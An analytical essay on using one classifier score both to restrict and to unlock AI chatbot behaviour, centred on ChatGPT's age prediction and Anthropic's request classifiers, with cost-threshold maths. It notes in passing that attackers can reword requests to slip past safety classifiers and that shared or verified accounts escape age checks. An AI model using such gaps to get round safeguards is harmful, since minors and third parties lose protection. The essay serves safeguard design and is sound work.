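# When One Safety Classifier Both Restricts and Unlocks Riskier Model Behavior

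## How one risk signal can both restrict and permit

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, estimates whether an account's user is under 18. Users who seem to be minors get ChatGPT for Teens, which has less gore, less sexual and violent roleplay, and some limits on features. Adults, as judged by the same estimate, get the ordinary version, with settings that teen accounts lack. Dual gating means using a single risk signal in this way, both to add safeguards for some people and to remove them so that others can do more.

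OpenAI planned the restrictions and the adult features together. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it promised to default to the under-18 version whenever it was unsure of someone's age, and to give adults a way to prove their age and "unlock adult capabilities". Reuters, in *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), linked the January launch to the company's preparations for allowing adult content. The restrictions are now running, but the most permissive part of the plan has not launched. Android Authority, in *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), reported in March that OpenAI had shelved its erotic "adult mode" indefinitely, and in September the Brazilian outlet A Crítica, in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), still gave no launch date.

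### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new cases into groups. Most classifiers produce a risk score before assigning a group. The score estimates how likely a user, request or action is to belong to the risky group. "Risky" here means only the group that the safeguards exist for, such as minors in age prediction. A threshold is the cut-off score that a designer picks to determine which action the system takes.

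*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a safety filter for Bangla-language chatbots whose classifier gives each prompt a probability of being unsafe. In the paper's experiments, the filter refuses any prompt that scores 0.43 or higher. It sends the remaining prompts to review if no label has a probability above 0.55, and lets the others through. A stricter setting for deployment lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35. A prompt that scores 0.40 is therefore refused under the deployment setting but not under the experimental one, because the threshold is a policy choice that the classifier does not determine.

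Dual gating usually needs two thresholds. The product applies extra safeguards to cases beyond the restriction threshold and permits more sensitive behavior in cases that meet the unlock threshold. Cases that reach neither stay in the default mode. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar scheme to control which questions a model may answer for which users. A low score lets the answer proceed, a high score produces a refusal, and for scores in between, the system adjusts the model's internal activity to steer the answer. Some products have no middle category, such as ChatGPT's age prediction, which puts an account in either the teen version or the adult one.

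To illustrate the two possible errors, suppose a product has 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to minors. The base rate, or the share of risky cases before any classification, is 10%. The product restricts accounts that score above 50% and unlocks adult material for those that score below 5%.

| | Restricted (above 50%) | Default mode (5% to 50%) | Unlocked (below 5%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
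| Minors | 75 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Adults | 45 | 160 | 695 | 900 |
| All accounts | 120 | 180 | 700 | 1,000 |

The 45 restricted adults are false restrictions (safe cases treated as risky), and the 5 unlocked minors are false unlocks (risky cases given a permission meant for safe ones). The error rate is 5% in both groups, but there are nine adults for every minor, so about a third of the restricted accounts belong to adults.

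The share of restrictions that are false depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to minors and the classifier handled each group as before. It would restrict 15 minors and 49 adults, so about three in four restrictions would be false. This share can't be calculated from the two 5% error rates alone.

A classifier is calibrated if about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% risk turn out to be risky, and likewise for other scores. This is a stricter requirement than ranking cases in the right order. In the second population, the classifier still ranks minors above adults as well as it did in the first, but only 23% of the accounts it scores above 50% belong to minors. If the scores were calibrated, more than half would. A designer who unlocks something "below 5% risk" needs that 5% to be accurate for the product's actual users, and has to check it again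 when the mix of users changes.

### Opposite ends, opposite treatment

Age prediction is the simplest form of dual gating, since the same score restricts the user when it is high and permits more when it is low. The inputs are mostly behavioral. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, lists the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the product, how they use the account and how long it has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) adds the user's stated age. The system uses these signals to assign the account to the teen or adult version, and a later prediction can change that assignment. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, an account OpenAI identifies as an adult's loses its teen protections by default and gains the adult features and settings.

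A false restriction affects an adult, who loses access to material they are entitled to and has to pass a step-up check to get it back. A step-up check is a further test for cases the score doesn't settle. Here, the user gives a selfie or government ID to Persona, an outside verification company. TechRadar, in *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, reported that some adults had been placed in teen mode and resented the loss of privacy involved in getting out. A false unlock affects a minor, who may encounter sexual roleplay or other content the safeguards are meant to block. The company is more likely to hear about false restrictions, because adults have a reason to complain and teenagers who wanted the adult version have a reason to keep quiet. Complaints alone would therefore make the system look too strict whether or not it was.

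People mostly benefit from appearing less risky, which here means older. But according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, adults on the free and Go plans may see ads, while teens currently see none on any plan. An adult on one of those plans who has no interest in the sensitive material would therefore be slightly better off if the system classified them as a teen.

### One high score, two responses

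When a user may be suicidal, a high risk score should both restrict some responses and permit others. Suppose a user writes for an hour about feeling hopeless and then asks what dose of a medicine is dangerous. The earlier messages make a detailed answer riskier, but they also make it more urgent to talk directly about the distress and to bring in other people.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to read a request in light of earlier warning signs, which short notes can carry over from one chat to the next. When the signs are strong, the model should withhold harmful details, try to calm the situation and guide the user toward support. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a further response for adults who have nominated a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects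 a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and if they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message without any chat details.

OpenAI does not describe a single score that controls both refusals and notifications. The refusals come from how it trains the model and the notifications from a monitoring system, so the two may share a signal only in the loose sense that the same words in a chat trigger both. Even so, the consequences for the user are linked. A novelist whom the system mistakes for someone in crisis may lose details the book needs and, after a mistaken review, get a call from a needlessly alarmed friend. A person in real danger whom the system misses may receive details it should have withheld and no encouragement to seek help, and a chance to intervene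 is lost.

Whether someone benefits from appearing more or less at risk depends on what they want. Someone looking for self-harm methods does better by sounding calm, while someone who wants another person to step in does better by sounding worse. Someone who fears a message to their family may say less, although Trusted Contact is optional and users can remove the contact at any time.

### A looser default for everyone the classifier does not flag

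In other cases the permission comes before any score. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and critical software providers, because its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws could do serious damage in the wrong hands. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, explaining that its safeguards had become strong enough.

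The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate from the model itself, that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). A flagged request goes to a less capable fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice. Opus 4.8 is used because it lacks the ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If the fallback model could complete them, this safeguard would protect much less. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the safeguards allow the company to offer the current version of Fable to all users, while approved organizations can apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model.

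The classifiers' output for each request determines which model answers it. The decision to release Fable to the public at all rests on how well the classifiers are expected to perform across everyone's requests. Everyone has access to Fable by default, without having to earn it with a low score, and the classifiers remove that access one request at a time. If the classifiers get worse, the public therefore keeps the same access until someone notices and acts.

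A biologist or security engineer who is wrongly restricted gets a weaker answer, which is milder than a refusal. Wrongly unlocking riskier behavior mostly hurts people outside the conversation, such as the staff and customers of a company whose network an attacker breaks into. Users benefit from making each request look harmless, and an attacker can keep rewording theirs. An honest specialist has less room to do this because their job involves the flagged subject. They are better off proving who they are and applying for the less restricted model.

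Real products mix these arrangements. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a setting for the company's coding agent, a classifier reviews each action before it runs, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. The classifier's presence is also the argument for a looser default, in which developers no longer approve every step by hand. ChatGPT's age prediction partly follows this pattern too. In announcing it, OpenAI wrote that its teen protections also allow it to "treat adults like adults".

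### Why designers share a signal

Cost is the obvious reason. One classifier needs one set of labeled examples and one run per case, and moving a threshold is far cheaper than training another model. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, built a content moderator around this idea. It gives each prompt or response a score from 0 to 100, and a platform can then use a cut-off of 20 for strict rules, 40 for moderate ones or 60 for loose ones. (Their score tracks how severe the content is, so a 40 does not mean a 40% chance of anything.)

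A shared signal also keeps a product consistent. If restriction and permission used separate classifiers, one could classify an account as a minor's and the other as an adult's, leaving it with both teen filters and adult features. That would be hard to explain to the user or a parent.

The third reason, personal data, is more debatable. The blunt alternative to estimating age is to ask everyone for ID. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), conceded that asking for ID in some cases or countries would compromise adults' privacy, though he thought the compromise worthwhile. A score built from information the company already holds can settle many cases, so only the remaining users need to show documents. But that information includes what people talk about, and some users would surely rather show a passport once than have software keep drawing conclusions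 from their chats. OpenAI lets users make that choice where verification is available, and it stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age. The shared signal reduces the number of identity documents users hand over, but it is less clear that it reduces intrusion.

Ding and colleagues found that existing moderators that did well under one level of strictness could do much worse under another, even after the researchers chose a new threshold for each level. They tested content moderation, where every threshold is used to restrict, so the result doesn't transfer directly to dual gating. But dual gating is at least as hard, because the unlock threshold may fall in a range of scores that nobody examined closely when the classifier was used only to catch likely minors.

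### One error, two harms

If a classifier can only restrict, a minor it misses gets the default mode, as they would have without the classifier. But when the same score also unlocks adult material, a miss can leave the minor worse off than having no classifier. In the table, 75 minors gain protection, 20 stay in the default mode and 5 get adult material that the default mode would have withheld. If each restricted minor gains a benefit b and each unlocked minor suffers an extra harm h, minors as a group benefit only when 75b is greater than 5h, so the harm of one false unlock must be less than fifteen times the benefit of one correct restriction. The 45 falsely restricted adults lose both the default mode and the adult material.

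This tradeoff is most severe in a product with no middle zone, because every threshold change that spares some adults a false restriction also moves some minors into the unlocked group. A default mode between the two thresholds makes these effects less closely tied, but it leaves many adults (160 in the table) without the permission they qualify for.

A second, independent check would help more. If it stopped nine in ten of the minors who got past the score, the 5 false unlocks would fall to an average of 0.5. The second check has to use different evidence, such as an identity document, because checking the same score again would repeat the same mistake about the same person. But the designer would then be collecting some of the personal data that the shared signal was supposed to make unnecessary.

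## Setting the thresholds when the two errors cost different amounts

The thresholds of 50% and 5% in the earlier table were arbitrary. To choose better ones, a designer has to decide how bad each error is relative to the others. After that, both thresholds follow from a few lines of algebra.

### From four costs to two thresholds

Let p be the probability that a case is risky, which here means the account belongs to a minor. The designer uses the default mode as the zero point and measures the other two treatments against it.

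| | Adult (safe) | Minor (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | loses r | gains h |
| Default mode | 0 | 0 |
| Unlock | gains f | loses L |

When the product unlocks riskier behavior, an adult gains a benefit f and a minor suffers a harm L. When it restricts behavior, an adult loses value r and a minor avoids h, the harm the minor would have suffered in default mode.

Unlocking an account has an expected benefit of f(1 − p) and an expected harm of Lp. The product should unlock when the harm is smaller than the benefit:

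Lp < f(1 − p), which rearranges to p < f/(f + L).

Restricting an account prevents an expected harm of hp, at an expected cost of r(1 − p). The product should restrict when it prevents more than it costs:

hp > r(1 − p), which rearranges to p > r/(r + h).

If f = 1, L = 99, r = 1 and h = 4, the unlock threshold is 1/100, or 1%, and the restriction threshold is 1/5, or 20%. Accounts between 1% and 20% stay in default mode.

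*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general form of this calculation. A classifier estimates how likely each possibility is, and the decision-maker takes the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though the less likely possibility were true. For example, an account at 25% risk probably belongs to an adult, but restricting it is still right under these costs. Elkan noted that costs need not be money and that multiplying them all by the same number leaves every decision unchanged. The designer therefore needs only a ratio, not a dollar figure for a child's exposure to sexual material. Here one exposure is as bad as 99 adults going without the adult features.

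Every cost has to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan gives the example of a German credit dataset in which turning away a good borrower cost 1, lending to a bad one cost 5, and a correct decision cost nothing. The 1 is profit the bank missed and the 5 is money it lost, so adding them gives the wrong total. This mistake happens not to change who gets a loan, but with three treatments, a similar mistake can change which treatment someone gets. If a designer measured an adult's loss from restriction against the unlocked version instead of the default mode, r would be 2, and the restriction threshold would rise from 20% to 33%.

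### When there is room for a default mode

A middle zone exists only if the unlock threshold is lower than the restriction threshold. Writing that out gives f/(f + L) < r/(r + h), and multiplying through leaves fh < rL, or

f/L < r/h.

In the example, 1/99 is well below 1/4, so the default zone is wide. The zone disappears when the extra permission is fairly harmless. If L were 3 instead of 99, the unlock threshold would be 25%, above the restriction threshold of 20%. No account would then do best in default mode, and the product would need only one cut-off, at about 22%.

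Some products have no default mode, even though the costs would justify one, so they can only restrict or unlock. The cost of restricting an adult instead of unlocking is f + r = 2, and the cost of unlocking for a minor instead of restricting is L + h = 103. The single threshold is therefore 2/(2 + 103), or about 1.9%.

Without a default mode, the single cutoff between unlocking and restricting is much closer to 1% than to 20%, because the harm of a false unlock outweighs the other costs. For an account with a 5% risk, unlocking has an expected cost of 4 relative to default mode, and restricting has an expected cost of 0.75. The product therefore has to restrict the account, although 19 in 20 such accounts belong to adults who would have been fine in default mode.

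The theory of leaving doubtful cases undecided goes back to machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow, a researcher at IBM, described the best way to do it in a 1970 paper that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Under Chow's rule, the machine chooses the most likely character if its probability is at least 1 − t. Otherwise it rejects the pattern and passes it on for a rescan or human inspection. The number t is the penalty for a rejection, on a scale where the penalty is 0 for a correct reading and 1 for a mistake. With two possible characters and t = 0.1, the machine rejects the pattern when each character's probability is between 10% and 90%.

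That zone is symmetrical because Chow weighted every mistake equally. Yiyu Yao's work on "three-way decisions" drops this symmetry. *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, Yao's guide to the subject, explains that a pair of thresholds represents how much wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection someone will tolerate, and that the losses assigned to the three possible decisions determine both thresholds. The formulas above are an example of this, with a zone from 1% to 20%.

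A character that Chow's machine rejects gets checked again, but an account in default mode may stay there. An adult with a 3% risk score therefore goes without the adult features indefinitely unless the product offers a further check.

### Good enough to restrict, not good enough to unlock

We can now apply the thresholds to a classifier that gives only a verdict, "minor" or "adult". In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the classifier misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. Press reports have given the 12% rate for ChatGPT's age prediction.

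| | Flagged as minor | Judged adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Adults | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All accounts | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |
| Share who are minors | 66% | 1.4% | 10% |

The share of minors in the flagged group is far above the 20% restriction threshold. Restricting all 133 accounts protects 88 minors, a gain of 4 each, and limits 45 adults, a loss of 1 each, for a net gain of 307.

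The group judged adult fails the 1% unlock test. Unlocking all 867 accounts gives 855 adults a benefit of 1 each and harms 12 minors by 99 each, for a net loss of 333. The same classifier, with the same accuracy, is good enough to justify the restrictions but not the adult features, because mistaking a minor for an adult is much worse than mistaking an adult for a minor.

A product that did both would end up at −26, slightly worse than giving everyone the default mode with no classifier. The harm from the 12 false unlocks cancels all the benefit of the restrictions. Unlocking would be worthwhile only if the classifier missed at most 8 of the 100 minors while still flagging 5% of adults.

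If the product has no default mode, unlocking becomes the better choice for the "adult" group, because its 1.4% risk is below the single threshold of 1.9%. Unlocking still means a loss of 333 compared with default mode, but restricting all 867 accounts would mean a loss of 807. A team that considers only the teen and adult versions could therefore correctly conclude that its classifier is accurate enough to choose between them, without noticing that a plainer version for everyone would have done less harm.

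With a risk score, we can do better than treating all 867 accounts alike. Suppose 600 of the adults and only 2 of the missed minors have very low scores. That group has a risk of 0.3%, and unlocking it brings a net gain of 402. The other 265 accounts, with 255 adults and 10 minors, have a risk of 3.8% and should stay in default mode. We can't tell from an overall miss rate whether a real classifier can separate its misses this well, so that has to be tested.

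### Different users, different stakes

The share of minors affects the two decisions in opposite ways. The next table keeps the error rates at 12% and 5% and changes only that share.

| Minors per 1,000 accounts | Risk in flagged group | Restrict? | Risk in group judged adult | Unlock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | No | 0.1% | Yes |
| 50 | 48% | Yes | 0.7% | Yes |
| 100 | 66% | Yes | 1.4% | No |
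| 200 | 81% | Yes | 3.1% | No |

Using the verdict both to restrict and to unlock is justified only when the base rate of minors is between about 1.4% and 7.4%. Below that range, too many of the flagged accounts belong to adults, and above it, too many of the accounts judged adult belong to minors. A company that tested its classifier on paying subscribers, few of them minors, could find that unlocking is justified for them, but no longer justified once the same system is extended to free accounts.

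Elkan proved a formula for correcting probabilities when the base rate changes. It takes an account's odds, meaning the probability that it is risky divided by the probability that it is safe, multiplies them by the new base-rate odds, and divides by the old ones. An account with a true risk of 1% in a population where 5% are minors would have a risk of about 2.1% where 10% are. The formula assumes that minors in the new population behave like minors in the old one, and likewise for adults. This is a strong assumption when a product moves to a country where teenagers or adults use it mostly for schoolwork.

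The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent purchase loses the bank the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a purchase is worth $20 if it was fraudulent and costs $20 in annoyance if it wasn't. So the bank should refuse a $10 purchase only if the risk of fraud is above 40%, but it should refuse a $1,000 purchase if the risk is above about 4%. An AI product could likewise use the same score with a looser unlock threshold for strong language than for sexual roleplay.

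L also differs between minors. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes cases where the harms are independent of the probabilities from cases where they aren't, and age prediction is probably one of the latter. A classifier is more likely to mistake a 17-year-old for an adult than an 11-year-old, and the 17-year-old may come to less harm. The threshold depends on the average harm among the minors the classifier misses. If that were 49 instead of 99, the unlock threshold would be 2% and the 867 accounts would pass. But to use this argument, a designer has to find out how old the missed minors are, which the miss rate doesn't show.

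### Paying for a step-up check

A step-up check can identify some of the adults in the middle zone. Doctors face a similar choice when a patient might have a disease and a further test is available. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for this choice. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. Testing makes sense only between the two, because outside that range no result would change the decision.

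de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, write the thresholds out in terms of the test's accuracy, and their equations carry over to unlocking with little change. Let s be the share of minors whom the check stops and v the share of adults who get through it. Add a cost c for every check, to cover the fee, the user's time and the loss of privacy. If a person who fails the check stays in default mode, the check has an expected value of

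vf(1 − p) − (1 − s)Lp − c.

The check is better than default mode when this is positive, and better than unlocking at once when it exceeds f(1 − p) − Lp. Solving for p gives a range in which the check is worthwhile:

- above ((1 − v)f + c) / ((1 − v)f + sL), and
- below (vf − c) / (vf + (1 − s)L).

Suppose the check stops 90% of minors and lets 95% of adults through. If c is 0.1, a tenth of what an adult gains from unlocking, the product should check everyone whose chance of being a minor is between about 0.2% and 7.8%. If c is 0.5, it should check only those between about 0.6% and 4.1%. If c is above about 0.84, the check isn't worth using at any level of risk. An informative test can therefore still be useless, and de Rooij and colleagues make the same point about invasive tests and clinics with few resources.

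The next table applies this to the 867 accounts judged adult, split as before into 602 with very low scores and 265 with higher ones.

| Treatment of the 867 accounts | Net gain if c = 0.1 | Net gain if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock all | −333 | −333 |
| Default mode for all | 0 | 0 |
| Unlock the 602, default mode for the 265 | 402 | 402 |
| Unlock the 602, check the 265 | 519 | 413 |
| Check all | 607 | 260 |

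If the ID check is easy, everyone should take it, including the people with the lowest scores, and the classifier is then needed only to pick out accounts for restriction. If the check is burdensome, unlocking by score has the benefit of sparing 602 people from it. The case for unlocking by score alone therefore depends a good deal on how much people mind showing an ID, and a company that exaggerates this burden will check too few people.

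Even the standard formulas may lead to too few checks, because they assume a test with a yes-or-no result and fixed accuracy. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many tests give a number, and that the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Ignoring this makes testing look less useful than it is. Estimating age from a selfie is a test of this kind, so the product could require an estimate of at least 25 from a user whose chats suggest a teenager and at least 20 from other users.

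Each additional check also prevents fewer errors as the error rate falls. Chow worked through an example with two equally common groups whose measurements follow bell curves. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, a machine that never withholds judgment is wrong about 16% of the time. Chow's formulas imply that setting aside the most doubtful third of cases cuts the errors to 4.5% of all cases. Cutting them to 1.8% requires setting aside just over half, and 0.05% requires 90%. The number t, the penalty for a rejection, also determines how many more rejections it takes to prevent one more error. That number is about 1/t, or about a hundred when t = 0.01.

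Sometimes nobody can put a price on checking an undecided case, but the company can only check a limited number in a given time. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) deals with this situation. If human reviewers can handle 100 accounts a day, the company can rank accounts by how much a check would improve the outcome and send the top 100. The cut-off then depends on which other accounts are waiting, so the same account might go to review on a quiet day and stay in default mode after a burst of new sign-ups.

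### Why small errors matter most near zero

All of this assumes that the classifier's probabilities are right. An error of one percentage point matters twenty times as much at the unlock threshold as at the restriction threshold, because each point of risk changes the value of unlocking by (f + L)/100 and the value of restricting by only (r + h)/100. If an account scores 1% but has a true risk of 2%, unlocking it has an expected loss of 1, as much as an adult gains from the adult features. If an account scores 20% but has a true risk of 19%, restricting it has an expected loss of 0.05.

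Classifiers can understate risk, which can unlock riskier behavior for the wrong users. Elkan observes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type that treats every piece of evidence as independent, usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Suppose 10% of users are minors, and a classifier learns that chatting about a job cuts the odds that a user is a minor to a fifth. That lowers the risk to 2.2%. If the classifier also counts being quiet during office hours as separate evidence of the same strength, although both signs come from having a job, it estimates the risk at 0.4% and the product unlocks. Not all modern classifiers share this flaw, but any system that counts overlapping evidence twice will understate the risk of the accounts it rates safest.

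Elkan adds that such classifiers still tend to rank cases correctly, and recommends finding the cut-off by experiment instead of trusting the formula. Here, that means finding the score below which 1% of real accounts belong to minors, whatever that score is. Other work on Chow's rule supports similar advice. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal once the probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each group did better at classifying remote-sensing images. The argument is mathematical, so it applies to teenagers' chats as well. For dual gating, it is a reason to test the unlock threshold on its own data instead of deriving it from the restriction threshold.

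Testing it takes a lot of data. To measure a risk of about 20% to within 4 percentage points, a company needs roughly 380 accounts whose true ages it knows. To measure a risk of about 1% with the same relative precision, to within 0.2 points, it needs about 9,500. At a 1% risk, a sample of 1,000 accounts would contain 10 minors on average and could easily contain 5 or 15. Even finding no minors in 300 accounts would only just rule out a risk above 1% with 95% confidence.

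The company also knows the fewest ages in the group where it needs them most, the users who have the adult version. Minors in that group are unlikely to complain or to verify their age, so the users who do come forward don't represent the group well. The company would have to pick accounts at random from those with the lowest scores and ask for proof of age, which would annoy the users the classifier was supposed to leave alone. Some of those it picks will refuse or leave, and minors are likely to be overrepresented among them.

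Chow proved that an optimal system's error rate can be calculated from how many cases it rejects at each threshold, without anyone identifying individual errors. Similarly, the share of minors among unlocked accounts can be estimated by averaging those accounts' risk scores, but only if the scores are accurate probabilities. If the scores are too low, the product will unlock too many accounts and the average will underestimate the share of minors among them.

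### Can anyone put a price on the harm?

Many people will object that a child's exposure to sexual material can't be weighed against adults' enjoyment of it, let alone at 99 to 1. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) raise a technical version of this objection in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, noting that the cost of withholding a decision is hard to state when it is measured in different units from the cost of a mistake.

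The usual reply is that any threshold already implies how much worse one error is than the other. Rearranging the unlock formula gives L/f = (1 − T)/T, where T is the threshold. A company that unlocks below 5% treats one false unlock as 19 times as bad as one adult going without. At 1% the ratio is 99, and at 0.1% it is 999. A company that declines to state a ratio may be using one it would be embarrassed to defend.

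Experts can choose thresholds that imply a very different weighting of the two errors from the one they would give on reflection. de Rooij and colleagues review a survey of 242 health professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, who on average would start treating tuberculosis at a 25% probability. That threshold implies that treating a healthy person is a third as bad as leaving a sick one untreated. Calculations from the same respondents' estimates of the harms gave a threshold of 2% to 3%, which implies that it is less than a thirtieth as bad. Doctors may feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent, which could explain the gap. De Rooij and colleagues don't settle whether this is a bias or a moral view that the calculation leaves out. The same question applies to unlocking. A company that provides sexual roleplay to a minor has acted, while one that leaves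 a minor in default mode has only failed to act, and a designer could reasonably make L larger for that reason alone.

The main alternative is to fix a maximum error rate. A company might decide that at most 1% of unlocked accounts may belong to minors, and then unlock as many accounts as it can within that limit. Franc and colleagues call this the bounded-improvement model. It doesn't require a company to specify how bad leaving a case undecided is, but they prove that it leads to the same kind of rule as specifying this would: accept the cases whose expected error is below some threshold, and reject those above it. Cases exactly at the threshold may have to be decided at random. A cap on errors therefore implicitly sets how bad leaving a case undecided is.

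A cap on average risk can let a company unlock accounts well above the cap, because the safest accounts pull the average down. In the example, the 602 accounts with the lowest scores have a risk of 0.3%, so under a 1% cap the company could also unlock about 145 of the 265 accounts at 3.8%. For those accounts, it would be accepting one exposed minor for every 25 or so adults, when it may have believed it was requiring 99. With the costs used above, these additions cancel the gain of 402 from the safer accounts. A company that wants at least 99 adults for each exposed minor should apply the 1% limit to the riskiest accounts it unlocks, not to the average.

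A cap can also limit the share of minors who get the adult features, to 2% for example. I think this answers the original objection better than a cap on the share of unlocked accounts.

A limit on the share of accounts allows more false unlocks as the number of adult users grows, while a limit on the share of minors gives each minor the same protection however many adults want the feature. In the example, unlocking the 602 accounts with the lowest scores would meet the 2% limit exactly, since they include 2 of the 100 minors, but unlocking all 867 would far exceed it.

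People can often agree on a decision even if they disagree about how much worse one error is than the other. Unlocking all 867 accounts is worthwhile only if wrongly unlocking a minor's account is less than about 71 times as bad as denying an adult access, because the group has 855 adults and 12 minors. Restricting the 133 flagged accounts is worthwhile as long as the benefit of protecting a minor is more than about half the harm of restricting an adult. Someone who thinks exposing a minor is 100 times as bad as restricting an adult and someone who thinks it is 10,000 times as bad would both keep the restrictions and refuse to unlock accounts based on this classifier's output.

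## Age prediction in ChatGPT and the plan to unlock adult content

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026, with the European Union to follow within weeks. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens as the restricted version. It also planned an "adult mode" for erotic chats, which never launched.

### How an account gets its age category

ChatGPT starts with the age a user gives. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it automatically gives the teen version to users who say they are between 13 and 17 and to users it estimates to be under 18. The estimate draws on what users talk about and when they are online, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 30 can still be put in the teen version, as can an adult who gave their real date of birth.

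OpenAI doesn't check documents when people sign up (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*), so it has to rely on the age estimate to identify users who lie about their age. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, or has incomplete information, it defaults to the safer teen version. The company hasn't explained how confident it needs to be. A new account has almost no history, so a very strict reading of the rule would put every new adult user in the teen version.

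The rule also does not prevent confident mistakes. The system may classify a 16-year-old with an evening job, an old account and an interest in tax returns as an adult with high confidence, in which case the rule to err on the side of caution when uncertain would not apply.

Predictions can change in both directions. If a new prediction moves an adult account into the teen version, OpenAI keeps the account active, emails the user and shows a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age. An account leaves the teen version if ChatGPT "determines" that the user is 18 or older, or if a verified date of birth shows that they have turned 18. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page what evidence ChatGPT uses to determine that a user is an adult.

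Repeated predictions can correct earlier mistakes, but they also give a minor more chances to be misclassified as an adult. Suppose a 17-year-old near the cut-off has a 5% chance of passing as an adult at each monthly update. If the updates were independent, the chance of passing at least once in a year would be 46%. Real updates draw on much of the same history, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%. An error rate measured on a single day therefore understates how many minors get the adult version at some point. This hardly matters for homework help, but one month of access to explicit material is long enough to do harm.

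Besides limiting gore and roleplay, the teen version reduces exposure to risky viral challenges and to content that promotes extreme dieting or body shaming. OpenAI also tells the model not to use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The version's own features include reminders for teens who seem to be taking shortcuts with an assignment and a study mode that asks guiding questions. Fowler (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that some of the protections did not work, so placing a teen's account in the right category does not guarantee that the teen is protected.

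### Verifying once, for good

An adult who wants to leave the teen version verifies their age with Persona, the outside verification company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Users in Italy may need both. If the person provides an ID, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. If Persona confirms that the person is 18 or older, ChatGPT removes the teen protections.

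After that, OpenAI no longer runs age prediction on the account. This makes sense for a single user, because an adult doesn't become a minor again. However, some accounts aren't eligible to verify, and the age settings don't show the option to verify to users whom ChatGPT already treats as adults.

Persona checks a person's age, but OpenAI then exempts the whole account from age prediction. If a verified father lets his 13-year-old use his login, the chats may soon be full of eighth-grade algebra and school gossip. A later prediction could pick this up on an unverified account and add the teen protections, but no prediction runs on the father's account. The same thing happens if someone sells a verified account or gives it to a younger sibling. OpenAI's help page lists no exception for accounts that change hands.

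Verification errors also last longer than errors in behavior-based age prediction. OpenAI receives either a date of birth or "an age prediction" from Persona, which suggests that at least some selfie checks estimate age from the face. A 17-year-old who looks 25 could pass such a check and stay exempt from age prediction until they turn 18 and the error no longer matters. If age prediction had misjudged the same teenager from their behavior, the error might have lasted a few weeks.

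The exemption makes the system more reliable for the person who verified their age, but leaves it unable to detect when someone else uses the account afterward. OpenAI could reduce this problem by continuing to look for a sudden change of user and asking for a new age check when it finds one, while keeping the account on the adult version until the check is done. But this would bring back some of the monitoring that users verified their age to escape. The current arrangement is probably a reasonable compromise for the ordinary adult version, but it would be harder to defend if the same account also gave access to erotica.

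### Adults in the teen version

Soon after the launch, TechRadar reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up with teen restrictions, and that the problem had already appeared in tests a couple of months earlier. Long-standing customers of the expensive Pro plan could be affected too. TechRadar suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on topics that interest teenagers could trigger the restrictions. This is plausible given the signals OpenAI lists, but the company hasn't confirmed which ones cause the mistakes.

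These reports show that the classifier wrongly restricts some adults and that people resent it, but they aren't enough to estimate how often it happens. A few hundred angry posts could come from a classifier that wrongly restricts one adult in a thousand or one in ten.

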